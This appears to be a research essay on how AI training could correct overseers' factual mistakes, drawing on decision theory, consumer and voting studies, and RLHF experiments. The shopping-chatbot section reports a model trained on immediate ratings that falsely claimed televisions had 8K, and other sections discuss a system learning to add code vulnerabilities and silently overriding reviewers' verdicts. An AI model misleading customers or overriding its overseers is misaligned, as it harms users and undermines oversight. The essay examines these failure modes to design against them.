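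Milli and Dragan proved that a robot that interprets a teacher literally does at least as well as one that interprets a literal person as a teacher. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person, so a robot that expects teaching can't do better with that person. By definition, a teacher also does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal person does.

The test used data from 60 people who moved around grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and the robot had to infer which. Some participants knew that a learner would watch them. Even with those participants, the literal robot did slightly better than the robot built on the teaching model, but the difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers who followed the teaching model exactly, the robot built on that model did better,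 as the theory predicts. Real teachers were less consistent, and the literal model described 30% of them better than the teaching model did.

A blend of the two models predicted people's behaviour far better but did not improve the robot's guesses about the tiles. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a better predictor can even be worse at inferring goals. They apply two models to nine demonstrations by people who each have one of two goals. One model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that the other does, but it assigns the true goals a joint probability of 12.5%, compared with 14.8% for the other. The better predictor is exactly right about how people behave. It is worse at inferring their goals because both models assume the goals are equally common, when one was twice as common as the other, and the worse predictor's error happens to compensate. Improving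 one part of a model of the overseer can therefore make the inferred preferences less accurate if another part is still wrong.

### Assuming that the overseer noticed a flaw, or missed it

The same question arises when a system corrects verdicts for factual mistakes. In the code review example, validity is worth +1 to the reviewer and a vulnerability is worth −5. Suppose the reviewer notices a quarter of the vulnerabilities. Valid programs with a vulnerability then get an average score of 1 − 5/4 = −0.25 and safe ones get 1, a gap of 1.25. The system calculates the weight of a vulnerability by dividing this gap by its estimate of the share of vulnerabilities the reviewer noticed.

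| Share the system thinks the reviewer noticed | Inferred weight of a vulnerability |
|---|---|
| 100% | −1.25 |
| 50% | −2.5 |
| 33% | −3.75 |
| 25% (correct) | −5 |
| 10% | −12.5 |

For some kinds of work, it is realistic to assume that reviewers notice a quarter of the flaws. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and about the same share of the planted omissions. If a system used one end of that range when the other was correct, its weight would be off by a quarter or a third, which may be good enough. But if reviewers notice one flaw in 100 and the system uses a rate of two in 100, the weight will be half what it should be. The model therefore has to be most accurate about the flaws that people hardly ever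 notice, which also most need correcting.

These errors change the size of the weight but not its sign. It can be worse to get the overall share right but be wrong about *which* flaws the reviewer noticed. This was the problem with programs A and B earlier, where the system learned to add vulnerabilities.

The two directions of error also do different kinds of harm. A system that wrongly assumes the reviewer noticed a flaw treats their approval as acceptance of the flaw. Ordinary RLHF makes this error, and the reviewer is unlikely to discover it because they don't know about the flaw.

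A system that wrongly assumes the reviewer missed a flaw overrides their preference. Suppose the reviewer wanted a quick prototype, saw the vulnerability and didn't mind. The system lowers the program's score from +1 to −4 and stops writing such programs. The reviewer can at least see that something has gone wrong, but approving more prototypes may not help, because the system can attribute every approval to the same oversight.

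Which error is worse depends on the stakes and on how many people would mind the flaw. With the weights above, delivering the program gains 1 if the reviewer doesn't mind the vulnerability and loses 4 if they do. Delivering it is better than delivering nothing only if the chance they mind is below 20%.

Suppose 200 reviewers look at a program with a vulnerability. A quarter of them notice it, and 90% of all the reviewers would reject the program if they noticed. Then 150 miss the flaw and approve, 45 notice it and reject, and 5 notice it and approve. Of the 155 who approved, 135 (87%) would have rejected the program if they had noticed the flaw, so assuming that they noticed would be a much worse error than assuming that they didn't. If only 10% of reviewers would reject a program for this kind of flaw, 195 approve and only 15 of those (8%) would have rejected it if they had noticed, so the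 system should treat approval as acceptance of the flaw.

So when a flaw is serious, hard to spot and unacceptable to almost everyone, assuming that people noticed it is usually worse than assuming that they missed it. The reverse is true when many people knowingly accept what the designer considers a flaw, as with the PRISM respondent who asked for "a false compassion". This calculation assumes that people who mind a flaw are no more likely to notice it than people who don't, which is probably false for experts.

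### How well language models predict beliefs and oversights

Average rates can help set the weight of a flaw, but correcting one person's verdict requires knowing what that person believed. Lang and Forré hope that large neural networks can supply this information. No published test seems to measure whether a model can predict which flaws a particular overseer will miss, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

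The closest evidence comes from predicting students' mistakes. In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) collected 1.7 million answers to mathematics problems from 5,000 students and asked four language models to predict whether a given student would answer a given question correctly. Always predicting a correct answer would have been right 51.3% of the time. The best model was only five percentage points more accurate.

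One of the four, Llama-3.3-70B, predicted a correct answer in 85.4% of the cases where the student answered correctly and 87.4% of the cases where they didn't, so its forecasts contained almost no information about who would make a mistake. A system with this bias would treat nearly every overseer as having noticed the flaw. The models did somewhat better at predicting common errors than individual ones, picking the most popular wrong answer 47.9% of the time, against 35.8% by chance. All four were open-weight models released by 2025, and stronger models may do better.

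Predicting a mistake is also easier than explaining it. One problem in the dataset asks how many batches of spice mix someone can make from 9 cups of chili powder at ¾ cup per batch. A student wrote 27 instead of 12, perhaps because they multiplied by 3 and forgot the 4. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, trained models on artificial examples of such errors, which made them better at inferring the misconception behind a wrong answer. A belief model needs a similar ability, but many verdicts lack the agreed goal and known right answer of a mathematics problem.

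Knowing a lot about a person seems to help predict their answers less than one might expect. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to over 500 questions and had it answer new ones as that person would. They compared these "digital twins" with the real people on 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range, so an average gap of one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

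| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| All their earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The full set of answers made the twins slightly better at telling people apart, but the gain in accuracy over demographics alone was not statistically significant. Peng and colleagues also list "hyper-rationality" among the twins' distortions, which suggests that twins may be poor at predicting mistakes. Most of the outcomes were attitudes and intentions, though, and a model might do better on a narrow question such as whether someone spotted a line of code.

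Models are also worse than people at taking account of what someone knows. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on stories in which a character may or may not know where an object is, and the character's knowledge affected people's answers much more than the models'. As *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out, tests of this kind only measure how well a model infers beliefs as a spectator, whereas a system in training also influences what its overseer believes.

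A model can't safely assume that a person misses the same errors it does. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that language models checking clinical notes were much worse at spotting omissions than false statements, while the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed both about equally often. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but a model that assumed physicians shared its weaknesses would probably overestimate how many false statements they catch.

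## How much of a disagreement is about facts

An overseer's verdict depends on their preferences as well as their factual beliefs, so it is harder to classify as a mistake than a student's answer of 27 when the right answer is 12. Correcting factual mistakes can resolve only the part of a disagreement that is about facts, so it is more useful when that part is large.

### One refusal, many explanations

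Suppose an AI system proposes a plan that costs 3, and two overseers, Ana and Ben, both reject it. Ana puts its chance of success at 20% and the value of success at 10. Ben puts them at 40% and 5. Each multiplies the chance by the value, gets 2, and decides the plan isn't worth the cost. Now suppose the true chance is 40%.

| | Chance they assign | Value of success | Expected value | Expected value at the true chance | Informed verdict |
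|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 4 | Approve |
| Ben | 0.4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | Reject |

Ana rejected the plan because of a factual mistake, and Ben rejected it because he doesn't value success enough to justify the cost. The system can't tell from the rejections who made the mistake, even if it knows the plan's true chance of success. Varying the cost doesn't help, because both would approve the plan at any cost below 2 and reject it at any cost above 2. Their choices reveal the exact product of belief and value, but not the belief or the value separately.

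The split matters once the system tries to correct anything. If it assumes that Ben is like Ana, it goes ahead with a plan that leaves him worse off by 1. If it assumes that Ana is like Ben, it drops a plan that would have left her better off by 1.

A false belief also doesn't always change the decision. Someone who thinks the plan has a 20% chance of success and values success at 5 is as wrong about it as Ana. But correcting the belief only raises the plan's expected value from 1 to 2, so they would still reject it, and by Bernheim's criterion the rejection isn't a mistake.

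Philosophers have argued for decades about whether desire can be separated from belief empirically. Donald Davidson charged that decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, improves on everyday psychology but can't separate the two. Mongin (2011) replies that the theory does overcome some of the limitations of everyday psychology.

### Betting on the outcome

An obvious way to separate Ana's and Ben's beliefs from their preferences is to offer them a bet. If a ticket pays $1 when the plan succeeds, Ana should pay up to 20 cents for it and Ben up to 40. Leonard Savage built his theory of probability around choices like these. He proved that if a person's choices meet certain consistency conditions, the choices fit a single set of probabilities and a scale of how much the person values each prize.

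But the price of the ticket reveals a person's belief only if they value a dollar equally whether the plan succeeds or fails. Otherwise, they have *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the value of a prize to them depends on how the world turns out.

The best-known example comes from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, adds that Mr. Smith might be a surgeon, so his wife would like to know what he really thinks of her chances. A decision theorist tries to find out by having him bet on the operation. Baccelli works through four ways her death might change Mr. Smith.

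| If his wife died, Mr. Smith would | His real estimate of her chance of survival | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoy money half as much | 50% | He thinks her chance is 67% |
| Care about nothing | 50% | He is certain she will survive |
| Give up worldly things and prefer to be poor | 67% | He thinks an impossible event is more likely than her death |
| Become more cautious about money | 50% | Which event he thinks is likelier depends on the stakes |

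The 67% in the first row comes from multiplying the probability of each outcome by the value of a dollar in that outcome. That gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if she lives and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if she dies, and 0.5 is two thirds of the 0.75 total.

In the last row, a dollar of winnings is worth a dollar to Mr. Smith if his wife lives, but winnings of x are worth only √x if she dies. He can bet on her death, which has a 50% chance, or on the operation succeeding and one particular ball out of five being drawn, which together have a 10% chance. With $100 at stake, he prefers the second bet, which is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, to the first, which is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. With $9 at stake, he prefers to bet on her death, because that bet is worth 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 and the other is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

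The bets in the last two rows break Savage's conditions, so an observer would at least notice that something was wrong with them. The bets in the first two rows satisfy all of the conditions, so an observer couldn't tell from the choices of a husband who would enjoy money half as much that 67% isn't his medical opinion.

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives a short proof that this can always happen. Take a person's real probability p(s) for each state of the world s, and the value u that they put on a prize. Choose any positive number γ(s) for each state, multiply the probability by it, and divide the value by it:

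[p(s) × γ(s)] × [u / γ(s)] = p(s) × u.

The new probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 1, but this multiplies every total by the same factor, so the person's ranking of the options stays the same. There are infinitely many ways to choose γ, and each gives different beliefs that fit the person's choices perfectly. Savage's theory picks out one set of probabilities only by adopting the convention that a given prize is worth the same in every state. Karni points out that no choice could refute this convention. In the terms used for Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, it is a normative assumption.

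### Why the split matters once someone learns the facts

A third overseer, Carla, shows why picking the wrong probabilities can do harm even when they predict the same choices. Like Ben, she thinks the plan has a 40% chance of success. But success would make her rich, so a dollar would be worth only three eighths as much to her as it would if the plan failed. Multiplying each probability by the relative value of a dollar gives 0.4 × 3/8 = 0.15 for success and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for failure. She therefore pays 0.15/(0.15 + 0.6) = 20 cents for the ticket, just as Ana does.

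Ordinary evidence wouldn't distinguish Carla from Ana either. Suppose a pilot test is twice as likely to go well if the plan will succeed than if it will fail, and it goes well. Ana's estimate rises from 20% to 33%, and Carla's from 40% to 57%. Carla still discounts her winnings, so both now pay 33 cents.

The difference appears if they don't run the pilot test but hear from someone they trust that the chance is 40%. Ana then pays 40 cents, while Carla still pays 20 because she has learned nothing new. A system that corrects factual mistakes in effect tries to predict this response, which is the only point on which the two explanations differ.

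Karni describes a similar problem in insurance, where customers can affect their own risk. An insurer may describe a customer's current choices correctly but attribute the wrong probabilities to the customer, and so misjudge what the customer will want after new information arrives.

### Asking about imaginary chances

Savage answered Aumann by describing the prizes more fully, so that "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded" count as different prizes. This removes the contradictions, but under the theory, Mr. Smith must then have preferences about impossible options, such as one that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails.

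Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, developed a theory that drops the requirement that people value prizes in the same way in every state. As Baccelli explains their approach, it has three steps:

1. The person makes ordinary choices. These reveal only the products of probability and value.
2. The person ranks imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities, such as a 30% chance of "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and a 70% chance of "$20 and the operation has failed". Since the probabilities are given, the person's own beliefs play no part, and the ranking reveals how they value each prize in each state.
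3. Dividing the products from the first step by the values from the second leaves the person's beliefs.

The method assumes that people value things the same way in imaginary choices as in real ones. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* shows that the method yields a unique set of probabilities. These can differ from the standard ones even when the person's choices show no sign of state dependence.

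A developer could use a simple version of this by asking each overseer, "If this plan had a 40% chance of success, would you approve it?" Ana would say yes and Ben would say no. The question is quick to ask, and the answer shows whether correcting an overseer's estimate of the odds would change their verdict, which a system needs to establish before overriding it.

Its weakness is that the answer isn't a real choice. People act on the beliefs they have, so nobody chooses between one option held with one belief and another option held with a different belief. Baccelli argues that any complete solution to the problem has to go beyond choices in this way. Karni's 2008 theory uses only choices, but it lets people choose actions that affect the outcome as well as bets on it. For example, someone could decide in advance which diet and which insurance policy to adopt after each possible result of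 a cholesterol test. Baccelli objects that theories of this type don't help when the person can't influence the outcome, and Mr. Smith can't influence whether his wife survives.

State-dependent utility is probably a minor problem for most verdicts on chatbot answers. A dollar is worth the same to a rater no matter what year a bridge opened, so a small bet, or a direct question about their confidence, should reveal their belief fairly well. The problem is more serious when the outcome affects the overseer's own life, as it might with a medical or business plan.

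### Which beliefs anyone can check

Even if a system knows exactly what an overseer believes, it still has to know whether the belief is false, which is much easier for some beliefs than for others.

| What the verdict depends on | Example | When someone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A present fact | The program has a vulnerability | Now |
| A future event | The robot will fall off the beam | After the robot has tried to cross |
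| A probability, or what would have happened otherwise | The plan had a 40% chance, or a rejected plan would have worked | Never directly |
| A word that mixes fact and value | The answer is "harmful" | Only the factual part |

The methods for correcting factual mistakes work best on facts about the present. When the mistake is about a future event, the developer can wait for the outcome, but by then the system may have learned from many more verdicts based on the same false belief.

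Probabilities are harder to check because one result says little about them. If the plan fails, that is only weak evidence for Ana's 20% over Ben's 40%. A developer could collect 100 plans that Ana gave a 20% chance, and if 40 of them succeeded, she would clearly be too pessimistic about plans like these. But someone has to decide which plans are alike, and an unusual plan may have no similar plans to compare it with.

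Plans that Ana rejects are never carried out, so the records contain results only for the plans she approved. Those results can show that she was too optimistic about the approved plans, but not that she was too pessimistic about the rejected ones. To find out, a developer could carry out a random selection of rejected plans, but only where failure would do little damage and she has agreed to the trial.

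Words like "harmful" and "helpful" combine several questions. Suppose two raters read a chatbot's instructions for a five-day fast, and both think about one reader in 1,000 will fall ill. One calls the answer harmful because the risk is avoidable. The other says adults may take such risks if they like. Their disagreement isn't about facts. If one rater instead expected one illness in 1,000 readers and the other expected one in ten, the disagreement might be entirely factual, but their ratings could be the same as in the first case. A developer who asks for a single harm score from 0 to 100 can't distinguish these cases. Asking separately how likely illness is, how bad it would be, and whether the risk is acceptable would at least show where the raters differ.

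### What pharmacists buy

Researchers have estimated how many real choices depend on mistakes by comparing people who know a lot about a choice with people who know little. The most careful comparison concerns headache medicine. In 2013, 100 Bayer aspirin tablets cost $6.29 on the website of the pharmacy chain CVS, while 100 tablets of the chain's own aspirin, with the same active ingredient, dosage and directions, cost $1.99. Buyers of Bayer may believe, wrongly, that it works better, or they may get something from the brand that they are happy to pay for.

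Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues studied this in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), using records of more than 77 million shopping trips by 125,114 American households between 2004 and 2011. The households scanned the barcodes of what they bought. The researchers also surveyed many of the shoppers about their occupations and asked them to name the active ingredients of five national brands of painkiller. The average respondent got 59% right, and pharmacists got 89%. Nurses did far better than lawyers, despite having less schooling and lower pay on average.

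Shoppers in general chose national brands for 26% of their headache remedies, while pharmacists did so for 9%. Part of that gap could reflect income or where people shop, so the researchers compared households with similar demographics that used the same chain in the same market and quarter. Pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely than other shoppers to buy the store brand. Shoppers who could name every active ingredient were 19 points more likely to buy it than shoppers who could name none.

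If the average shopper would buy like a pharmacist once they knew what pharmacists know, then by these figures roughly two thirds of national-brand purchases (17 of every 26) depend on a factual mistake. Using the adjusted gap of 15 points, the share is a little under 60%.

The researchers extended the comparison to chefs and to hundreds of other categories, and found that the share is much lower for other products.

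| Products | Experts | How much less often experts buy national brands |
|---|---|---|
| Headache remedies | Pharmacists and physicians | 15 percentage points, where the average shopper's share is 26% |
| Salt, sugar and baking soda | Chefs | 12 percentage points, where the average shopper's share is 40% |
| 50 health categories | Pharmacists and physicians | About a quarter less often |
| 241 food and drink categories | Chefs | 2% less often |

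Chefs mostly buy the same branded food as everyone else, presumably because brands of food taste different and people have their own favourites. So even among supermarket shoppers, the share of a disagreement that is factual varies. It seems to be high when the products are physically identical and low when they differ in ways people can experience for themselves.

### Whether the uninformed were mistaken

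All of these estimates assume, as Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge, that a brand has the same true value to informed and uninformed shoppers, so everyone would be better off weighing the options as an expert does. If pharmacists also have different tastes, some of the gap reflects those tastes rather than mistakes.

Suppose that 26 of every 100 ordinary shoppers buy the national brand. Two different accounts fit the purchases exactly. If ordinary shoppers have the same tastes as pharmacists, nine of the 26 really prefer the brand and 17 are mistaken. But if pharmacists are less attached to brands than ordinary shoppers are, perhaps 20 of the 26 would still buy it after learning everything a pharmacist knows, and only six are mistaken.

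Some people buy brand-name painkillers for reasons that a pharmacology lesson wouldn't change. In a report carried by WJCT (2013), a public radio station, one man said he didn't want his wife to think he was cheap, and a woman said Bayer reminded her of her grandmother. Neither reason requires a false belief about aspirin. A lawyer's case is less clear. He said he had paid a couple of extra dollars because he didn't want to spend time working out the difference. He would probably switch if someone told him the pills were the same, but it was reasonable of him not to investigate.

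Bronnenberg and colleagues have several replies, which together are fairly convincing for painkillers. Working in health care didn't predict buying store-brand salt and sugar, as it should have if health workers were simply thrifty or disliked brands. The pattern isn't perfect, since chefs did buy more store-brand painkillers. Free samples at work don't seem to explain the result either, because occupation still made a sizable difference among people who weren't currently working. And among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and believed that store brands were just as safe, a college education or a health-care job made little further difference, as one would expect if the experts differed from other shoppers mainly in what they knew.

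People with health-care jobs not only know more facts than others but also know which facts matter and how to use them, so part of the gap may reflect better reasoning rather than the correction of any particular false belief. Learning the truth could also leave a buyer worse off if, through the placebo effect, believing in Bayer makes it relieve a headache better.

The same test would be useful for AI overseers. Suppose security experts reject programs with a certain vulnerability more often than ordinary reviewers do. They may notice it more often, or they may have become experts because they care more about security. A developer could check whether ordinary reviewers who noticed the vulnerability rejected the programs as often as the experts did. If so, that would suggest the experts differ mainly in what they notice.

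### Simulating an informed electorate

Political scientists have tried to measure how much people's votes depend on what they know. Some think that people who know little about politics can still vote much as they would if they knew more, because they rely on simple cues. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels discusses an example from Samuel Popkin, in which President Ford tried to eat a tamale without removing the corn husk. Popkin suggested that voters can use a candidate's familiarity with their culture as an easy test of whether the candidate can relate to their concerns. Bartels says he has no idea whether Mexican American voters would have been right to infer that Ford cared less about them than his rival Ronald Reagan did.

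In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Bartels tested the general claim with surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose that among women of a certain age, income and region, 60% of the well informed and 70% of the poorly informed vote for the incumbent. The method then gives each poorly informed woman in this group a "fully informed" probability of 60% of voting for the incumbent. Repeating this for every kind of voter simulates an election in which everyone is equally well informed.

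On average, people's actual probability of voting for a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from their simulated probability if fully informed. Many of these differences cancelled out because information would have moved voters in opposite directions. But incumbent presidents still did almost five points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have with a fully informed electorate. When simulations also let turnout change, more knowledge mainly leads more people to vote and to lean more firmly towards the side they already favoured, so most of the changed votes cancel out.

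Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied a similar simulation to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 election surveys. Althaus concluded that surveys often misrepresent the mix of opinions in a society because the public's knowledge is modest overall and uneven across social groups. This should worry developers who average ratings from the public, because if one group of raters understands a subject better than another, the average combines informed preferences with uninformed ones.

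These results are weaker evidence about mistakes than the painkiller results. Bartels could match voters by age or income, but not by how much they cared about politics, which is one of the main reasons people become informed. Two retired teachers with the same income may vote differently because one cares deeply about foreign policy, and she may read the news for the same reason. The simulation attributes the whole difference to what she has read. Elections also lack an independent reason to think that the experts are right, like the one the identical pills in the two aspirin bottles provide.

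### When values shape beliefs

The simulations treat beliefs as a cause of votes, but people's loyalties also influence what they believe. The American Prospect quotes two examples from Bartels. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse during Reagan's eight years as president, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. In a 1996 survey, most Republicans said the budget deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, although it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. The parties usually differ less in factual knowledge than these examples suggest, and some respondents may just have been expressing dislike of a president.

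Both beliefs are false and easy to check. But if a Democrat's dislike of Reagan led them to believe that inflation rose, telling them the real figure may not change their opinion of him. A belief model would wrongly predict a change, because it would treat the belief about inflation as a reason for that opinion.

Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) found this pattern in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*. Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. In seven survey experiments over 11 years, the researchers gave some participants the correct figure. These participants lowered their estimates, but their attitudes to immigration barely changed. The researchers suggest that the false belief may result from people's attitudes rather than cause them.

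In Lang and Forré's terms, the size of the immigrant population may have had a weight close to zero in these people's verdicts. Correcting their beliefs about it would then change their verdicts very little, even though the error was large. The finding shows that a system can't count people's false beliefs to estimate how much of a disagreement is about facts. Facts may still matter to views on immigration, since the experiments concerned only the number of immigrants, and people might respond more to facts about crime or wages.

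### Errors and disagreements in labelled data

Developers face a smaller version of this problem whenever the people who label their training data disagree. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from legitimate disagreement by asking people for their reasons and then asking whether those reasons held up.

The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it open. Suppose the first sentence is "The restaurant was half empty on Friday" and the second is "The restaurant was unpopular." One person may answer "true" because popular restaurants fill up on Fridays, and another may answer "open" because one evening is weak evidence. Both answers are defensible, but someone who answers "false" because they misread "half empty" as "half an hour's wait" has made an error.

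Four annotators labelled 500 such pairs and wrote an explanation for each label, giving 1,933 explanations. In a second round, each annotator judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if the people who had chosen it no longer accepted their own reasons for it, and as legitimate variation if they stood by those reasons, even when the other annotators disagreed.

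The researchers then tested whether software could find the errors without the second round. Standard error-detection methods did much worse than both people and language models. GPT-4 was the best automatic system tested but still did worse than the human annotators. Much stronger models have appeared since.

In this procedure, each person decides on a second look which of their own answers were mistakes, so nobody has to assume that the majority or an expert is right. That avoids the main weakness of the comparisons with pharmacists and informed voters. But the only new information the annotators received between rounds was one another's reasons. People can catch a misread word on a second look, but a reviewer who doesn't know that a line of code is dangerous will probably still accept "no security problems" as a good reason for approving it. The written reason is still useful because it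 shows the developer which belief to check.

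## Whether to correct an overseer's verdict or inform them and ask again

Once a developer knows which false belief lay behind a verdict, the system can respond in two ways. It can work out what the overseer would have said if they had known the truth, and act on that without telling them. Or it can show the overseer the facts and record a new verdict. Both designs aim at the *informed verdict*, but in the first the system, rather than the overseer, decides that the original verdict was a mistake.

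In the code review example, a silent correction changes the verdict on program A from +1 to −4, on the assumption that the reviewer missed its vulnerability. Informing the reviewer means pointing out the vulnerable line and asking again. If the reviewer wants secure software, both approaches give −4. If the reviewer only wants a quick prototype, the new verdict is still +1, so the silent correction would have overruled their preference.

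| | Correct silently | Inform and ask again |
|---|---|---|
| What the system has to know | The facts, what the overseer believed, and what they want | The facts, and how to explain them |
| Cost to the overseer | No extra time | A second look at the output |
| How it goes wrong | A bad model of the overseer overrides a sincere verdict | The overseer misreads the facts, or whoever picks the facts steers them |

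### Light bulbs before and after the facts

In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) measured how much people's choices change when they learn a relevant fact. They had 1,533 Americans choose between one compact fluorescent light bulb (CFL) and four traditional incandescent bulbs. Both options normally cost about $4, but a CFL lasts longer and uses about a quarter of the electricity. Most participants made 15 choices at different prices, read two screens of information, and made the 15 choices again. They had $10 to spend, and one of their choices, picked at random, was carried out.

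The informed group read that eight years of light costs $56 with incandescents and $16 with a CFL. They then had to type in the difference, and 89% eventually got it right. A control group read about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in use.

The information raised the amount people would pay for the CFL, relative to the incandescents, by $2.30 on average. At equal prices, about 77% of the informed group chose the CFL, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. So some people had been choosing incandescents by mistake, but nearly a quarter still wanted them after learning what they cost to run.

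A silent correction based only on the facts could have been badly wrong. A system that assumed buyers knew nothing about the savings and cared only about money would have added $40 to the value of a CFL, when the real change was $2.30. Some buyers probably knew about the savings already, others dislike CFLs, and some may not have taken in the information. In a survey afterwards, only about 30% of the informed group gave the savings figure they had read, and the information's effect on them was about a third larger.

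Two results of the experiment are encouraging for a developer who wants to ask people twice. Some participants skipped the first round of choices, and their choices after the information closely matched those of people who had already answered once, so there was no sign that people stuck to their first answer to be consistent. Half of the informed group also read about the CFL's drawbacks (it contains mercury and takes time to warm up). Their valuation rose by only 35 cents less than that of people who read only about the savings, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

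Allcott and Taubinsky can treat the $2.30 as a measure of people's mistakes only if they assume the information was a *pure nudge*, meaning that it informed people and drew their attention to energy costs but did nothing else. They call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. Participants might also have paid more because they thought the researchers wanted them to, although the researchers found no evidence of this.

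Information mattered less in a second experiment, at a home improvement retailer, where it had no statistically significant effect on which bulbs people bought. The researchers could rule out an effect much above five percentage points. J-PAL, a research centre that summarises such experiments, adds that giving shoppers information along with a coupon didn't make the coupon more effective. The shoppers may have been too distracted to use the information, or may have had it already.

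Allcott and Taubinsky also estimated the effect of a ban on incandescents, which resembles a silent correction that treats everyone as mistaken. They found that a ban would leave consumers worse off by $0.44 per pack sold, because the people who really wanted incandescents would lose more than the misinformed would gain. A $3 subsidy for CFLs would leave consumers better off by $0.26, because people who strongly preferred incandescents could still buy them. These figures leave out pollution and other reasons for a ban.

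### Asking after the consequences are known

If an overseer's false belief is about the future, there may be no fact to show them yet. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the verdict after the overseer has seen the consequences or a simulation of them.

Their main example is a shopping chatbot. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the products' features. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, so the rating depends on how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has just shaped those expectations. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

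In the hindsight version, a simulator works out how the purchase would turn out, and the rating comes afterwards. A false claim can still change what the customer buys, but it can't change whether the simulated television has 8K. Suppose the television doesn't have 8K, and that, with invented numbers, it would be worth 1 to the customer with 8K and is worth −1 without it.

| What the chatbot tells the customer | Customer's belief that it has 8K | Decision | Value as judged immediately | Value as judged in hindsight |
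|---|---|---|---|---|
| That it has 8K | 90% | Buy | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | −1 |
| That it does not | 0% | Don't buy | 0 | 0 |

The chatbot scores higher by lying under immediate ratings and by telling the truth under hindsight ratings. Liang and colleagues stress that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. If it gave the television a 30% chance of having 8K, the lie would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and the chatbot couldn't raise that score by lying more convincingly. Accuracy still matters, because if the simulator put the chance at 70%, selling the television would score 0.4 and the chatbot would learn to sell it.

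Liang and colleagues had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in one of the two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating straight after the conversation, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating once buyers knew whether the product met their requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
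| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have slightly preferred the chatbot that misled people.

The training ratings came from a language model that played the customer, so the study doesn't show what would happen if people supplied them. The researchers also told participants what to look for, which removed any doubt about what they wanted. A real customer might discover that they don't care about 8K. A single outcome can also mislead. Ana's plan in the earlier example was worth trying at a 40% chance of success, but an overseer who had just watched it fail might reject it. Hindsight helps with such plans only if the system averages over many outcomes.

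### What people do with the evidence

In the light bulb and shopping experiments, people received one simple fact that settled the question. But overseers of advanced AI systems will often have to work through evidence they only partly understand. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this with help from an AI in *Confirmation Bias*.

In their preliminary experiment, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions after discussing them with a chatbot. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time, and the people who used it were right 69%. Another group also read the chatbot's arguments for both answers and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the chatbot alone.

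The main experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes, or about 16 hours each in total. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave.

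The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Many treated finding no contradiction as confirmation. One became more confident in a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed" it.

It is reasonable to become somewhat more confident when a search finds nothing. If 75% of answers are right and a search exposes one in five of the wrong ones, an answer that survives the search has a 79% chance of being right. But someone who reasoned this way would also reject the answers the search exposed, so their average confidence in the wrong answers would fall from 75% to about 63%. The participants' confidence in the wrong answers rose, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding nothing or missed contradictions they should have noticed.

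The list of points did not help much either. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

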